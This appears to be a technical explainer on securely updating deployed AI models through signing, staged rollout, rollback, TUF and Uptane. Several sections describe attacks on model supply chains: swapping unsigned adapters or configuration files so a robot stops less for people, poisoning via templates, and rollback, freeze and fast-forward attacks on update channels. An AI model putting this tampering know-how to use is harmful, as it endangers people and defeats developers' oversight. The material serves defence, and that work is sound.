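# Secure, staged and reversible updates to deployed AI models

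## What does it mean to update an AI model that is already in use?

Developers keep changing AI models after release. They retrain the models to fix faults or add abilities, rewrite the instructions that steer them and replace the software that runs them. Each change has to reach the machines that run the model, which may be cars, warehouse robots, servers in a data centre or computers that belong to someone else. A fleet is all the servers, devices or copies that run versions of one model under one update process.

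Many of the methods for updating models come from ordinary software. Phone makers and cloud companies have long known how to prove where a file came from, try a new version on a few machines first and go back to the old one if something goes wrong. These methods are harder to apply to models because a model that has got worse tends to go on giving plausible answers, whereas a broken program often crashes or reports an error. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) gives the example of a content filter that starts to block valid answers after an update, while the system keeps running and its response times look healthy on the dashboard.

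A safety regression occurs when an updated model behaves less safely than the previous version, for instance by helping with dangerous requests that the previous version refused. One bad answer may be enough to reveal it. An aggregate regression is detectable only by comparing many responses, users or devices.

### What an update can change

The most thorough kind of update replaces the weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds. GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, received five major updates in its first year, each with new training, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

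A less expensive way to update a model is to add an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the base model's behaviour without replacing it. In the common method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the developer freezes the base model and trains only the adapter. Each adapter fits one version of the base model. On any other version its effect is undefined, as Cesarano and Monperrus point out, and no standard tool enforces the match. Keeping adapters matched to their base models can take considerable work. Apple let app developers train adapters for the language model in its operating systems, but warned them that they might need several versions of the training toolkit, one for each range of system versions among their users. A developer who asked for the next toolkit in the Apple forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit* was told that Apple no longer supports adapters as of version 27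 of its systems.

An adapter can also change a model's safety behaviour without the developer intending it. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) cites several studies in which training on harmless data weakened a model's safeguards. In the experiments in *RefusalGuard* (2026), LoRA training on school mathematics problems made two models substantially less safe, though training on harmful material had a larger effect. But in a test in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), LoRA training on harmless data raised a small Llama model's refusal rate from 82% to 95%. Developers therefore have to measure the change, because they cannot predict its direction from the training data.

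The system prompt is the text that an operator places before every conversation. Changing it can alter a model's behaviour quickly without a full update, Lucas Hansen, cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI, told Fortune (2025). Operators can also change the instructions accidentally. In July 2025, a change to code upstream of xAI's chatbot Grok restored discarded instructions, and Grok departed from its intended behaviour for 16 hours, xAI said in a statement reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

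An update can also change the serving code, which loads the weights, feeds them text and picks each next word. Operators change this code to save time and money, and tend to assume that doing so won't affect the model's behavior. Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, using three models of roughly 1 billion parameters with random sampling switched off. They moved each model from a reference framework to vLLM, a widely used serving engine, without changing the weights. The Llama and Gemma models' scores barely changed, but the Qwen model's scores changed significantly on 10 of 11 measures.

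Masoudian and colleagues attribute this to how vLLM carries out its arithmetic, but a difference in default settings may also explain it. Their table shows that, for Qwen alone, the reference framework applies a penalty on repeated words by default and vLLM does not. They do not list this penalty among the settings fixed for the test. Under either explanation, the same weights gave different answers. Where the divergence was large, more individual answers switched between right and wrong than the change in the overall score suggested.

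*OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a stricter rule for serving changes to OCRia-1, a model that transcribes documents. The team kept a change only if the new code reproduced the old results bit for bit, or if the score on 749 documents stayed within the noise of the previously served model. The first condition is about as strong as such a check can be. The second is weaker because a loss smaller than the noise passes, and several such losses can add up when each version is compared only with its predecessor.

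Default settings complete the list. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, went through three changes in the spring of 2026 that left the weights alone, as the company recounted in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*:

- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks, from high to medium. Internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits. Users complained that the tool felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.
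- On 26 March a change meant to clear old reasoning once, from sessions idle for over an hour, began clearing it at every later turn because of a bug. The model seemed forgetful and repetitive until a fix on 10 April.
- On 16 April Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of answers. Weeks of testing had found no regression. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the line went out again on 20 April.

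These were losses of quality, and nobody has claimed that they made the model dangerous, but the mechanism would be the same for a safety regression. During those weeks, programmers who called the same models directly through Anthropic's API (the interface for other companies' software) got none of the three changes, while Claude Code users got one or more, depending on the date and session.

### Why the version of the weights is not enough

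A version number such as 4.6 therefore gives little information about the system in use. Developers sometimes deliberately release one model in different configurations. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September 2026, are two configurations of one model, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes additional safeguards in Fable that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A record of the weights alone would not distinguish the two products.

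A better unit is the model package, which is everything that goes onto a machine together. It consists of the weights, any adapters, the tokeniser (which cuts text into the pieces a model reads), the configuration and any system prompt. Even this leaves out the serving code and the rules that decide which server handles each request. In August 2025, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs, which made the answers worse. The fault affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change to load balancing, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). To reconstruct what a given user got, an operator needs to have recorded the package, serving software, settings and route with the response.

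Programmers pin the components of an ordinary application with a lockfile, which lists the exact version of each. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that AI systems need an equivalent and do not have one. The problem is worst for customers of hosted models, because the provider can change the model without changing its name or address. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) reports a possible case in which database code from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a check for safe encoding the next. The trial was small and manual, with 25 prompts and a few runs of each, so the difference could be due to chance. The paper acknowledges that a customer cannot tell whether such a difference comes from new weights, a new safety policy, new serving code or randomness.

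### Who controls installation

Who controls the machines running the model strongly affects how fast a change arrives, what the developer can observe afterwards, and whether the developer can reverse it.

A developer that hosts its own model has the most control. It can send traffic to a new version, compare the responses of both versions and restore the old one for everybody. Restoring a version takes time, however. OpenAI could rewrite a system prompt on a Sunday night but needed about 24 hours to bring back an earlier GPT-4o without disrupting the service. Updates can take longer still when partners also host the model. Anthropic began deploying its fix for the misrouted requests on 4 September 2025 and completed it on its own platform and Google's cloud by 16 September, and on Amazon's by 18 September. Privacy controls also restrict when Anthropic's engineers may look at conversations,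 especially ones that users have not reported, which made the fault harder to find.

Vehicles, robots and phones run models locally. *Edge-Cloud Collaborative Computing on Distributed Intelligence and Model Optimization* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) mentions two reasons, the very short reaction times that automated driving demands and the privacy of sensor data, and also notes that such devices have limited computing power and battery life. The manufacturer or operator can push an update, but a device may be switched off, out of coverage or busy with a task, so several versions run side by side for a while. The developer sees only what the devices send back, and a recall, like any other update, reaches each machine only when it comes online.

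Copies that customers run, or that the public has downloaded, are the hardest to reach. The developer can publish a better version and urge people to take it, and a contract may oblige some customers to, but nobody can recall open weights once others hold them. Old versions linger. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, examined requests to hosted open-weight models in the last quarter of 2025 and found older variants such as Qwen2.5-72B still in use after newer releases. (They run a measurement service, and the sample is the traffic visible to it.)

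The hosts also change what they serve. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) audited 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models. Some endpoints' outputs differed more from those of the reference weights than a different model's outputs would have. The audit took place in the summer of 2024, and those hosts may have improved since. The developer can still learn about these copies only from outsiders' measurements and users' reports.

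### Two example fleets

Two hypothetical fleets make it easier to put numbers on the differences. The first is a hosted assistant that gives 100 million responses a day from servers its developer controls. The second is 10,000 robots, each of which has its own copy of an 8-billion-parameter model and makes 100 safety-relevant decisions a day, such as whether to stop for a person. Together the robots make 1 million such decisions a day, a hundredth of the number of responses the assistant gives. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone take up 16 gigabytes on each robot.

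Suppose an update adds one harmful output per 100,000. The assistant then produces 1,000 extra harmful outputs a day, and the robots produce 10. If only 1% of each fleet has the update, the assistant still produces 10 extra a day, but the robots produce only one every ten days. The fault is much harder to notice in the robots, where each occurrence may injure someone.

### Hashes, signatures and keys

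Before a robot installs a 16-gigabyte update from a network, it needs some assurance of where the update came from. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Changing a single bit of the file produces an entirely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash.

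A hash alone is weak evidence that a file is genuine, because an attacker who replaces the file can also replace the published hash. The developer therefore uses a digital signature. It generates two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it installs on every machine in the fleet. It then uses the private key to compute a signature over a document. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature was made for exactly that document with the matching private key, but cannot produce a new signature.

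A signature shows that the holder of the private key vouched for the file. It is not evidence that the model behaves well, and it does not show how the weights were produced. Cesarano and Monperrus observe that if an attacker tampers with the training run before the model is signed, the poisoned model still carries valid credentials, and that repeating the run and comparing hashes would not expose the tampering, because two runs of the same training yield different weights.

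### The pipeline in outline

An update to the robots passes through nine stages. The developer *builds* the new model package and *evaluates* it against the version in service. The package goes further only if it passes a release gate, a condition set beforehand, for example that the robot must stop for people at least as reliably as it did before. The developer then *signs* a manifest, a list of the files in the package with a hash of each, and *publishes* the package on its download servers. The developer also publishes update metadata, which are signed records of which package is current, who it is for, and when the record expires.

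Each robot *verifies* the signatures with its public key, computes the hashes of the received files and rejects the package if anything doesn't match. It then *installs* the new version, ideally beside the old one and when it can safely pause, such as while on its charger.

At first only a canary group does this, say 100 of the 10,000 robots. The operator watches them for a fixed soak period, then *widens* the update to larger groups, with a release gate at each step. This procedure is called a staged rollout. The operator continues to *monitor* the robots after the last group has the update, because rare faults may appear only after more decisions than the robots made in the early stages. If the update proves harmful, the operator *withdraws* it, usually by rollback, a deliberate return to an earlier version. To roll back the hosted assistant, the operator directs traffic back to servers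 with the old package. To roll back a robot, the operator must be able to reach it, and the robot must either still have the old package on its disk or have time to download it again.

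## How can a machine check that a model file comes from its maker?

A maker and the machines that check its signatures must use the same format for signing a package of many files. In 2025, a working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a shared format for AI developers called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Engineers at Google, NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer led the work.

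### Signing and checking a package

Suppose the robots' package holds seven files: four weight files of 4 gigabytes each, an adapter, a tokeniser and a configuration file. Going by the accounts of Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, and Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), a signing program would handle it like this:

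1. It computes a hash of each file, for example with SHA-256.
2. It writes a manifest, which here has seven entries, each with a file's path and hash.
3. It puts the manifest into an in-toto statement, a standard form for signed claims about files.
4. It signs the statement with the maker's private key and puts statement and signature together in one envelope.
5. It adds whatever a recipient needs to check the signature, such as a certificate, and saves the result as a small separate file, by default `model.sig`.

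The maker ships the signature in a separate file beside the model, so the method works for any model format and doesn't require changing the weights.

The robot checks the signature first, because without that check the manifest could have come from anyone. It then hashes its own copies of the seven files, and verification fails if any file is missing or doesn't match the manifest. Red Hat demonstrated this with a small IBM language model. They signed the model and verified it, then deleted its configuration file, and the next check failed.

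The robot also has to know beforehand whose signature to expect. An attacker can sign an altered package with a key of their own, and that signature will be mathematically valid. The signature file may even contain the matching public key. The OMS software therefore has no default method of verification, and whoever runs a check must specify the key, certificate or identity they trust, according to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025). (Sigstore is the open-source signing project that maintains the software.)

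A missing signature must also count as a failure. An attacker who controls the download server can delete `model.sig`, so a robot that installs unsigned packages with a warning has no protection. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, makes this argument for servers in data centres and accepts that the attacker can then stop a server from starting.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, recommends in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) that the machine verify the files right after the download and ideally again just before loading them into memory, since another program could change them in between. Kliukovkin measured how long such checks take on a cloud server. Hashing the files while they downloaded added less than 0.1% to the delivery time. A separate pass afterwards added 13 seconds (7%) for 14 gigabytes and about 20 minutes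 (53%) for 140 gigabytes. The check before loading has to be a separate pass. The robots' 16-gigabyte package is close to the smaller size, though a robot's disk may be slower than the server's.

### Why the manifest has one hash per file

The maker could instead compute a single hash over the entire package, which CoSAI considers acceptable for small models. With one hash per file, however, a computer can hash many files in parallel. Recipients can also verify only the files they use, which helps because hubs often offer the same model in several formats. The maker can also hash extremely large files in portions. When the developer changes only the configuration file, the signing program has to rehash only that file before it signs the new manifest.

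Red Hat gives another reason, that checking one signature over a whole package requires loading all of it into memory. This seems to be wrong, because a program can hash a file piece by piece as it reads it. Kliukovkin did this with 140 gigabytes on a server with 32 gigabytes of memory.

If each file were signed separately, an attacker could combine files from different releases, such as the weights from June and the tokeniser from March, and every signature would still be valid. A single signature over the manifest prevents this because it covers which files belong together as well as their contents.

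### Who holds the key

The OMS software gives the maker several methods for signing a model. The methods differ in what the robot has to store beforehand and in what an attacker needs to forge a signature.

| Method | What the robot stores | What a forger needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary key pair | The maker's public key | A copy of the private key |
| Certificate | The certificate of an authority that the operator trusts | A copy of the private key, or a false certificate from the authority |
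| Hardware module | The maker's public key or an authority's certificate | Access to a computer that can send signing requests to the module |
| Sigstore | The maker's expected identity and the public keys of Sigstore's services | Control of the maker's account or build system |

An ordinary key pair is the simplest to set up. But if the private key leaks, the operator has to install a new public key on all 10,000 robots.

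A certificate is a signed statement from an authority that a public key belongs to a named maker. The maker can switch to a new key and get a new certificate for it without changing anything on the robots, because they store only the authority's certificate. NVIDIA signs its models this way. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* instructs users to download its certificate from NGC, the online catalogue that also supplies the model and its signature. An attacker who took over the catalogue might be able to replace all three, so a careful operator would get the certificate once, confirm it through another channel, and keep it.

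A hardware module is a device that stores the private key internally and signs on request. An intruder on the build server may be able to request signatures while the access lasts, but cannot copy the key and use it elsewhere.

Sigstore removes the need for a long-lived key. The developer, or an automated build job, logs in through an identity provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a short-lived certificate that ties a key to that identity. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the certificate's lifetime as long enough to sign one model. A recipient checks that the certificate names the expected identity. For IBM's Granite models, IBM's *Signature verification* lists that identity as an IBM email address and the provider as IBM's own login service. Nobody can steal the key months later, but an attacker who takes over the account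 can still sign, so the maker has to guard its logins as carefully as it would a key.

For robots with poor connections, a certificate whose private key is stored in a hardware module looks like a better choice than Sigstore. Kliukovkin writes that checking a Sigstore signature requires access to Sigstore's public services, and recommends keys or certificates for isolated sites.

### What a public log adds

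Sigstore also records each signing in a transparency log, a public list that it can add entries to but can't remove them from unnoticed. The signature file includes the time of signing and proof that the log contains the entry, and the robot checks both. An attacker who takes over the maker's account therefore can't produce an acceptable signature without leaving a public trace.

The trace helps only if somebody looks for it. Suppose the robot maker signs one package a month, and an intruder uses its build account to sign another. The robots will accept the intruder's package because its signature and log entry are both valid. If the maker runs a program that compares the log with its list of planned releases, the program may find the extra entry within the hour, and the maker can stop the download before many robots have installed it. Sigstore tells signers to watch the log for their own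 identity, and was still developing a tool for this in October 2025.

An insider with access to the signing account can still sign a model in the company's name, or sign two versions for two groups of customers. The log will contain the signatures, but somebody has to notice them. Some descriptions therefore overstate what the log prevents. Sigstore states that monitoring prevents a rogue insider from releasing models in the company's name, and Google (2025) claims in a blog post that the log rules out split-view attacks, in which different users receive different versions.

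The log records who signed a file but not which registry distributed it, as *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out. A signature file made with an ordinary key or certificate contains no log entry, so a thief who copies such a key can sign files with it without any public record.

### What an attacker can change when only the weights carry a signature

Suppose now that the maker signs the four weight files but not the adapter, the tokeniser or the configuration file. Signing only some files is common, according to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026). An attacker who takes over the download server can't alter the weights without detection, but can replace the three unsigned files.

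The attacker might train a new adapter of, say, 60 megabytes that makes the robot less likely to stop for people in dim light. The robot verifies its 16 gigabytes of weights, finds them genuine and loads the false adapter on top. The robot is now dangerous, even though more than 99% of the package is exactly what the maker released.

Altering the configuration file takes even less work. If the file sets how high the model's confidence score for a person must be before the robot stops, the attacker can raise that threshold with a text editor. In the package for a hosted assistant, the attacker could delete a safety rule from an unsigned system prompt.

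*Conjunctive Poisoning* describes an attack that uses templates and metadata the signature doesn't cover. According to the paper, signing the whole release and verifying all of it when the model runs would prevent the attack entirely. People rarely do this on open model hubs because they treat templates and configuration files as code for users to edit.

Listing all seven files in the manifest closes the gap, as long as the robot rejects files that are not on the list. Sigstore's *Releases* describes an option in the OMS software to ignore such files. With that option on, an attacker can add an adapter as an eighth file, and the folder will still pass the check. If the robot's software loads any adapter it finds in the folder, it will then run weights that nobody signed.

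When an adapter and its base model come from different makers, valid signatures show that each maker released its part, but not that the parts belong together. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) calls for checks that cover both parts and bind them to each other. One way would be for the adapter's maker to include the hash of the intended base model in the signed statement, so that the robot can refuse any other base. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that there is a similar gap when users run a compressed copy that a third party made from signed weights.

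### Signing at each hand-over

A model often passes through several organisations before it reaches a robot. Google describes a typical sequence in which one team trains a large model, another adapts it to a task and a third builds it into a product. If only the last team signs the model, the robot's operator has no evidence about the earlier steps.

CoSAI recommends that each organisation verify what it receives and sign what it passes on. The organisation should sign a model as early as possible. If it waits until publication, an insider could alter the model after training ends, and the signature would then cover the altered version. CoSAI also considers it worthwhile to sign again at publication.

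The paper proposes that organisations sign claims about a model as well as file hashes. A provenance claim states the process and inputs that produced the model. Other claims could state a property of the model, such as its score on a particular test. Recipients decide whose claims to trust, and can set their machines to reject a model that lacks the required claims.

For the robots, the laboratory that trained the base model could sign the model's hash. The robot maker would verify that signature, train an adapter, and sign a statement identifying the base model, the training dataset and the finished package. A testing company would sign a claim that robots running this package stopped for a person in 9,990 of 10,000 trials. The robots would install the package only if all three statements were present and valid. If the dataset later turned out to contain tampered examples, the maker could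 look up which packages used it. The test claim would apply only to the package with that exact hash, so after even a small change to the configuration file, somebody would have to repeat the trials. This requirement is inconvenient, but the operator of a dangerous machine should probably want it.

These signatures show who made a claim, but the claim may still be false. CoSAI's remedy is for recipients to stop trusting anyone who makes a false claim, which works only if someone discovers that the claim is false. An outsider with the package can check a reported test result by repeating the test. Claims about training data are much harder to check because, as Cesarano and Monperrus observed, repeating the training does not reproduce the same weights.

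So far, developers have put little of this into practice. Version 1.1.1 of the OMS software signs the list of files, and its documentation lists signed model information as future work. In *Model Transfer and Attestation Lifecycle*, project contributor ralphbean asks how to handle the signed records as a model moves from training to Hugging Face, the largest public model hub, and on to a company's own systems. Most publishers on Hugging Face haven't made the claims they would need to sign. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that only 7.1% of 1.92 million models there declare their training datasets in the hub's metadata. IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI* describes a step in this direction, IBM's machine-readable records of the models and datasets behind Granite 4.0.

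### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in the NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. It signs them just before publication, so the signature doesn't protect against earlier tampering. IBM announced that it signs all Granite 4.0 models on Hugging Face, and its *Granite* page advertises signing alongside the newer version 4.1. IBM's user instructions still call the feature experimental and warn that it may change in ways that break existing tools.

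The status of OMS at Kaggle, Google's model hub, is less clear. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) lists Kaggle among the hubs that have integrated OMS, but also describes the work as a prototype and an experiment. In this design, the hub signs each model using the uploader's identity during upload, then verifies the signature and displays the result.

The newest counts of signing across Hugging Face seem to be from 2023 and 2024. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits (signed records of changes) in 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21%. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) ranked Hugging Face last of the four in both the number and quality of its signatures. Both studies predate OMS, so they are weak evidence of how many publishers use it now.

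Software that runs models seldom checks signatures unless someone sets it up to. NIM, NVIDIA's packaged software for serving models, automatically compares checksums of the files it downloads, which catches damaged files. But users have to check NVIDIA's signature themselves by finding the exact model version, downloading the model, signature and certificate, and running the OMS software.

In mid-2026, KServe, a widely used open-source system for serving models, had no built-in signature check for models from ordinary cloud storage or model hubs. Kliukovkin had proposed one, and the project's developers were still reviewing it. Administrators who use Kubernetes, which KServe runs on, can install an add-on that checks models before they start, described in Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes*. According to Kliukovkin, the add-on checks only the workloads that an administrator has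 labelled.

There appear to be no published figures on how often anyone verifies a model's signature, but indirect evidence suggests that many developers don't. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes a recurring pattern of developers' code loading models without locally checking their identity or integrity. The tools are also new. Google presented version 1.0 of the OMS software as its first stable release in April 2025, but the package listing for version 1.1.1, from that October, still labels it alpha.

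The operator of a robot fleet can sign every package itself and program the robots to refuse any package without a valid signature, without waiting for the hubs or serving tools to change their defaults. It will still need other defences, because a harmful or outdated package can have a valid signature.

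## How can the update channel be attacked when every file is signed?

A signature shows who released a package, but not whether it is the current one or the right one for a particular machine. Suppose version 12 of the robots' package sometimes fails to recognise a child as a person, and the maker fixes this in version 13. Version 12 still has a valid signature, so an attacker who takes over the download server can offer it again, and a robot that checks only signatures and hashes will install it.

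### Four attacks on the update channel

Bringing back version 12 would be a rollback attack, in which an attacker uses the update channel to make a machine accept an outdated version. The Update Framework's *Security* lists it among ten known attacks on software update systems. Three others on the list apply readily to models:

- In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps answering update requests with old records. Robots that still run version 12 ask every night for something newer, receive a genuine signed record that lists 12 as the latest, and never learn about 13.
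- In a mix-and-match attack, the attacker combines files that the maker never released together. A signed manifest prevents this within one package, but a robot may have several. Suppose the maker ships the person detector separately, and the new main model expects confidence scores from 0 to 100 where the old detector gives scores from 0 to 1. If an attacker pairs the new model with the old detector, no score ever reaches the threshold for stopping.
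- A fast-forward attack exploits the defence against rollback. Robots that refuse lower version numbers have to remember the highest number they have seen. An attacker who briefly gets hold of signing keys can sign a record numbered 1,000,000. The robots will then reject the maker's genuine next release as outdated.

### The Update Framework

The Update Framework (TUF) is a specification for preventing these attacks. Work on it began in 2009, after Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers. TUF works regardless of what the files contain, so a maker can use it for models as well as programs.

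TUF divides the signing of update metadata among four roles, each with its own keys:

- The root role signs the list of keys that machines should trust for every role, including root itself.
- The targets role signs the name, size and hashes of each file that machines may install. It can delegate part of this work, for example to the supplier of the person detector, who then signs a separate list.
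- The snapshot role signs the current version numbers of all these lists, which shows the robot which ones belong together.
- The timestamp role signs a short statement of which snapshot is the latest, and renews it often.

Every record has a version number and an expiry date. A role can have a threshold, the number of its keys that must sign a record. If the root role has five keys and a threshold of three, a thief with two of those keys can't sign anything a robot would accept. TUF recommends keeping the root, targets and snapshot keys offline. The timestamp key has to stay online because an automated process uses it, perhaps every day.

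### One update check, step by step

Suppose a robot runs version 12 and has stored version 3 of the root record. Its nightly check goes like this:

1. The robot notes the time and uses it for every expiry check, so that a record can't expire halfway through a slow update.
2. It asks for version 4 of the root record. If there is one, enough of the keys in version 3 must have signed it, and enough of the keys in version 4 as well. The robot repeats this until it finds no further version, then checks that the newest has not expired.
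3. It downloads the timestamp and checks the signature, version number and expiry date. If the number is the same as last night, nothing has changed and the check ends. If it is lower, the robot reports a possible rollback attack.
4. It downloads the snapshot and compares it with the hash in the timestamp. After checking the signature and expiry date, it confirms that no list in the snapshot has a lower version number than before, and that none has disappeared.
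5. It downloads the targets list, checks it against the snapshot in the same way, and finds the entry for version 13 of the package.
6. It downloads the package, stopping at the listed size so that an attacker can't fill its disk, and compares the hashes. Only then does the installer get the files.

The version numbers stop the rollback attack, and the snapshot stops the mix-and-match attack. The expiry dates limit how long a freeze attack can last. If each timestamp is valid for one day, an attacker can hide version 13 for at most about a day before the robot detects that its newest timestamp has expired.

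TUF does not specify what the robot should do then. If it stops working, anyone who can block its network connection for a day can shut it down. If it keeps working, the attacker has kept an outdated model in use, though the operator can at least find out. A sensible compromise might be to let the robot work for a few more days at reduced speed while it alerts the operator.

### What a thief gains from each key

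The specification describes the consequences of losing the root and timestamp keys. The other rows of this table follow from the checks above. They assume the thief has enough keys to meet each role's threshold and can answer the robots' requests, for instance from a hijacked download server.

| Stolen keys | What the thief can do |
|---|---|
| Timestamp | Hide updates until the snapshot expires, but not install anything new |
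| Snapshot | Nothing, provided the timestamp includes the snapshot's hash |
| Timestamp and snapshot | Hide updates until the targets list expires, combine lists from different dates, or carry out a fast-forward attack on the lists |
| Targets | Install a malicious package if the snapshot omits the hash of the targets list |
| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | Install any package until the maker replaces the keys |
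| Root | Appoint new keys for every role and install any package |

To save space, TUF allows the snapshot to give only the version number of the targets list, which makes the attack in the fourth row possible. A thief with the targets keys can write a false list, give it the same number as the genuine one, and pass every check. The robot maker has only a few lists, so it should include their hashes in the snapshot.

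To revoke a stolen key, the maker signs a new root record that no longer lists it. A robot that has been in storage for a year can catch up by stepping through each root record it missed. When the timestamp or snapshot keys have changed, robots delete their stored timestamp and snapshot, so a false version number of 1,000,000 no longer blocks updates.

However, an attacker who controls the download server can delay revocation by withholding the new root record. Robots will then keep accepting the stolen key until the old root record expires. A shorter expiry period reduces this delay, but the holders of the offline root keys then have to meet more often to sign a new record.

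There is no comparable remedy for stolen root keys. If attackers get enough of them, The Update Framework advises the maker to assume that they have already installed malware on affected machines, and to replace the keys by some route other than the update channel. For the robot fleet, this could mean sending technicians to 10,000 robots.

### Uptane: deciding which machine gets which version

A maker may want different machines to install different packages. Uptane adapts TUF to cars, trucks and other ground vehicles, which contain many small computers called electronic control units (ECUs). Each ECU needs software that suits its hardware and works with the software on the vehicle's other ECUs.

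Uptane uses two repositories. People control the image repository, which holds the software and a signed record of each file. They update it fairly rarely and can keep its keys offline. The director repository is automated. When a vehicle sends a signed report of its installed software, the director looks up the vehicle in a database, works out a compatible set of updates, and signs instructions that name the electronic control unit (ECU) that each file is for. It does this on demand, so its keys must be online.

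The vehicle's main unit then carries out full verification by running the TUF checks on both repositories' records and accepting a file only if the records agree on its name, length and hashes. An attacker who has stolen the director's keys can therefore choose only among files the manufacturer has released. The records should also include a release counter and a list of suitable hardware, which prevent the attacker from choosing an old file or one for a different ECU. To install malicious software, the attacker would also need the image repository's offline keys.

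The same design would suit the robots. A director could assign version 13 to the 100 robots in the canary group and version 12 to the rest, or give robots with longer arms a different configuration file. An intruder who took over the director could disrupt the rollout but could not make the robots run the intruder's own model.

#### The weakness of partial verification

Some ECUs are too slow, or have too little memory, for all these checks. Uptane lets them do partial verification, which checks the time and the director's targets list but nothing from the image repository. Uptane's deployment guidance acknowledges two drawbacks. An attacker who has the director's targets key, which the manufacturer has to keep online, can make such an ECU install malicious software if they can also send messages on the vehicle's internal network. The ECU also doesn't process root records, so it has no fully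 secure way to stop trusting a stolen key.

Lorch, Larraz and colleagues used formal methods to examine partial verification in *A Comprehensive, Automated Security Analysis of the Uptane Automotive Over-the-Air Update Framework* (2024). They wrote a mathematical model of Uptane and used software to search it for sequences of events that broke any of eight security properties. They repeated the search with attackers of different strengths, from one who could only interfere with network traffic to one who had stolen the image repository's root keys.

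The search found five known vulnerabilities and six that the researchers count as new. According to their table, three of the six are attacks that nobody had described before, and the other three are known attacks that need a less powerful attacker than people had thought. For example, an attacker can install arbitrary software on these ECUs with just the director's keys, whereas earlier researchers had assumed that this required the image repository's targets keys.

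One freeze attack requires no stolen key. The attacker blocks time messages to the ECU, so its clock stays at the last confirmed value. Old records then never appear to expire, and the attacker can replay them indefinitely. The standard doesn't clearly require the ECU to abandon the update when no valid time message arrives. Version 2.1.0 of the deployment guidance says in one place that the main unit should continue without an updated time, but elsewhere says that every ECU should skip ahead and report an error.

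The team also found a rollback attack that needs no stolen keys. It works if a manufacturer leaves out two optional features: raising the version number whenever a record changes, and listing the version of each image. Together, these omissions leave the ECU unable to detect an old image, though neither looks serious on its own.

Uptane's standards body accepted the findings. Version 2.1 fixed the flaws behind two of the new attacks, in which the attacker resends an old report of a vehicle's software to the director, and work on the freeze attack was still in progress when the paper appeared. The study is strong evidence about the design but weaker evidence about real vehicles, because Lorch and colleagues knew of no complete, freely available implementation to test, and manufacturers may have added protections of their own.

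This lesson is fairly easy to apply to the robots. A computer that can run an 8-billion-parameter model can also check a few more signatures, so it should always do full verification. The risk is greater for the small controllers in the same robot, such as those for the motors and brakes. An attacker who can reprogram the brake controller can do harm without changing the model.

### Testing the checks on a small offline computer

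Cars can usually reach their manufacturer's servers, but some machines run AI models with no network connection and receive updates on a USB stick. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) tested update checks for such machines on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, inexpensive computer. Both authors work for a company that develops software in this area, and they have published their code and data.

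Each update was a "knowledge pack" containing text passages, a search index, and a signed manifest with hashes. It left the model's weights unchanged. The system used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches for passages related to a question and puts them into the model's prompt. The original pack held 950 passages from 28 Wikipedia articles. Versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters answered the questions.

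The authors compared two checkers. The basic one verified the signature and the hashes. The layered one also checked that the pack was newer than the installed one, that it had not expired, that its signing key was not on the revoked list, and that it suited the device's embedding model (the program that turns text into numbers for the search). They gave both checkers eleven packs:

| Pack | Basic checker | Layered checker |
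|---|---|---|
| Valid newer pack | Accept | Accept |
| Older pack | Accept | Reject |
| Current version issued again | Accept | Reject |
| Expired pack | Accept | Reject |
| Pack for a different embedding model | Accept | Reject |
| Pack signed with a revoked key | Accept | Reject |
| Pack signed with a revoked key, but naming the current key | Accept | Reject |
| Pack signed with an unknown key | Reject | Reject |
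| Pack with an altered passage | Reject | Reject |
| Pack with an index from another build | Reject | Reject |
| Validly signed pack with poisoned passages | Accept | Accept |

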